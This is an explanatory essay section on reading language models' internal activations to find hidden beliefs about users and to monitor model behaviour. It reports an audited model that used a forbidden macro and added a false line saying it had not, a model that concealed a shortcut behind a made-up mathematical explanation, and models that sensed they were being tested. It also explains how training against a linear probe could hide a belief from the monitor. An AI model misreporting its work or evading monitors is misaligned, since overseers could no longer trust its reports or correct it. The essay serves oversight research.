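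Since many features are active in almost any text, Cywiński and colleagues ranked them by

score(f) = average activation of f × ln(1 / d_f)

where d_f is how often feature *f* is active across a large collection of text. A feature that is active at half of all tokens has its activation multiplied by only 0.69, while one that is active at one token in 10,000 has it multiplied by 9.2. Rare features, such as one for women's clothing, therefore rise to the top of the list.

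Reading the activations did worse than prefilling partly because the model can refuse a direct question without using its secret, in which case the gender isn't in the activations the auditor reads. On ordinary requests, where the model needed the gender to answer, the logit lens and the autoencoder helped significantly in most tests. The same readouts from the original model, which had no secret, gave no useful information about the gender, so the helpful signal must have come from the fine-tuning. However, one method sometimes produced words for both genders, which misled the auditor.

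Prefilling succeeded, but it isn't a safe general method because it forces the model to complete a sentence. A model with no belief about the user's gender would still name one. An overseer would need to compare the completions with those of a model known to have no such belief.

The test was also easier than real oversight in one respect, because the auditor knew what kind of secret to look for. The model learned the hidden belief in training and held it about every user, so the results don't show how well these methods would find a hidden judgement inferred from what one person wrote. Cywiński and colleagues add that secrets arising from ordinary training may be more spread out in the network and harder to find.

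Activation decoders can also find information that a model doesn't disclose when asked. Huang and colleagues asked Llama-3.1-8B for large prime numbers and included the answer in the question as a "top-secret shortcut". When they asked how it got the answer, its explanation tended to describe clever mathematics instead. Decoders applied to its activations were much more likely to reveal the shortcut.

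### Beliefs about users in Anthropic's audits

Before Claude Opus 4.6 was released, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues investigated an early version's mistake about users' native language. This is the clearest case of an audit that used a model's belief about the user. They point out that nobody would have thought to ask whether the model believed the user was Russian. To find this belief with a probe or a question-answering decoder, they would have had to suspect it first, but the autoencoder's descriptions included it without anyone looking for it.

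A second case, from the audit of Claude Mythos Preview, involved a belief about whoever would check the work. The model was told to complete a task without using macros, which are stored sequences of commands. It used one anyway and added a line to its code stating that it had not. The descriptions of its activations mentioned a grader and presented the line as a way to mislead the grader, but the model's output did neither. The model may have been responding to a grading program rather than a person, but the same method could reveal a model's belief that a user won't check its work.

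Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also checked whether the model believed it was being tested. They sampled 50 tokens from each response and flagged the response if the description of any token treated the conversation as a test. More than 5% of responses were flagged in 10 of 16 sets of tests, including seven in which the model never wrote that it suspected a test. Making the tests more realistic lowered the rate or left it unchanged. But these rates don't measure how strongly the model believes it is being tested. In a test about blackmail, the model openly mentioned a test in more responses than the method flagged, apparently because the 50 tokens often missed the relevant passage.

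### False alarms and expense

In the same study, the method also flagged 2 of 50 ordinary coding conversations. Both were about designing tests for AI, so the method had picked up their subject. With so few conversations, the true rate of false alarms could be from about 1% to 14%. At the study's rate of 4%, a service with a million conversations a day would have to review 40,000 of them. If the model was deceiving 100 of those users and the monitor caught every case, only about one alarm in 400 would be real.

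Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview (2026) describes one way to reduce the number of transcripts people have to review. During training, the company tracked features for concepts such as deception and unsafe behaviour, and flagged transcripts in which a feature was more active than in 99% of a comparison set. Claude then grouped the flagged transcripts and removed groups with harmless causes, such as a story in which a character deceives someone. People reviewed the most worrying of the rest.

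Beliefs about users would need a further filter, because most of them are harmless. A model that takes someone for a beginner and explains more is responding appropriately. An alarm therefore has to depend on a change in behaviour as well as the belief. For example, the monitor could rerun a flagged request without the cue that produced the belief, and alert a person only if the answer became more accurate.

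Compute also limits how much a monitor can read. A linear probe needs only a weighted sum for each token, but an autoencoder writes about 500 tokens to describe one activation vector. Describing every token of a 1,000-token answer would take about half a million tokens. A monitor could run probes on all conversations and generate descriptions only for the few that look suspicious, but it would then miss any belief that nobody had trained a probe to find.

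### Profiling by the monitor

A monitor that reads the user model also profiles the user. Huang and colleagues, for instance, trained their decoder on attributes such as employment and marital status. The activations may already contain inferences like these as numbers that disappear after the conversation, but a monitor turns them into text that a company could store, search, sell or give to the police.

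Some oversight doesn't require this. Auditors can use invented users before a model's release, as Cywiński and colleagues did. A monitor in a live service could record that the model changed its answer for a suspicious reason and discard the attribute. It could also look only for beliefs such as "this person won't check", which are closer to the misbehaviour than class or nationality. But even that belief is a judgement about a real person, and a list of users the model considers gullible would help a fraudster.

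### Training that hides the signal

Suppose a developer finds that a model behaves worse towards users who seem unlikely to check its work, and decides to train the belief away. The developer adds a penalty to the training loss:

total loss = task loss + λ · P(won't check | h)

Here *P* is the output of a linear probe on the activations *h*, and λ sets the size of the penalty. The probe measures only one direction in the activations. Suppose the activations are two numbers and the probe uses only the first. Training could change (3, 0) to (0, 3), so that the probe detects nothing, while later layers could learn to use the second number and the model could treat the user as before.

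A more flexible readout would be harder to evade, but the incentive to evade it would remain. The blog post *What Claude Thinks But Doesn't Say* raises the worry that, with autoencoders, rewarding a model for harmless-looking descriptions could teach it to satisfy whoever reads them. Anthropic reports that it never used feature activations as a direct training signal for Mythos Preview, though it sometimes fixed training problems it had found through them.

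Fixing the cause of a problem is safer than penalising the model when a monitor detects it. For example, removing the mismatched translations from Opus 4.6's training data removes the incentive to guess a user's native language. But a developer who keeps retraining until the monitor stops flagging problems may select a model whose problems the monitor misses. Reserving one readout for a final check, and keeping it out of all training decisions, would help to detect this.

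The signal could also weaken without any such pressure. In a May 2026 report, AISI identified more than twenty ways oversight could get worse, and warned that future systems may not have internal representations that people can interpret. A probe that reads one model's representation of its users may not work on the next model, so developers would have to retest it on each new one.
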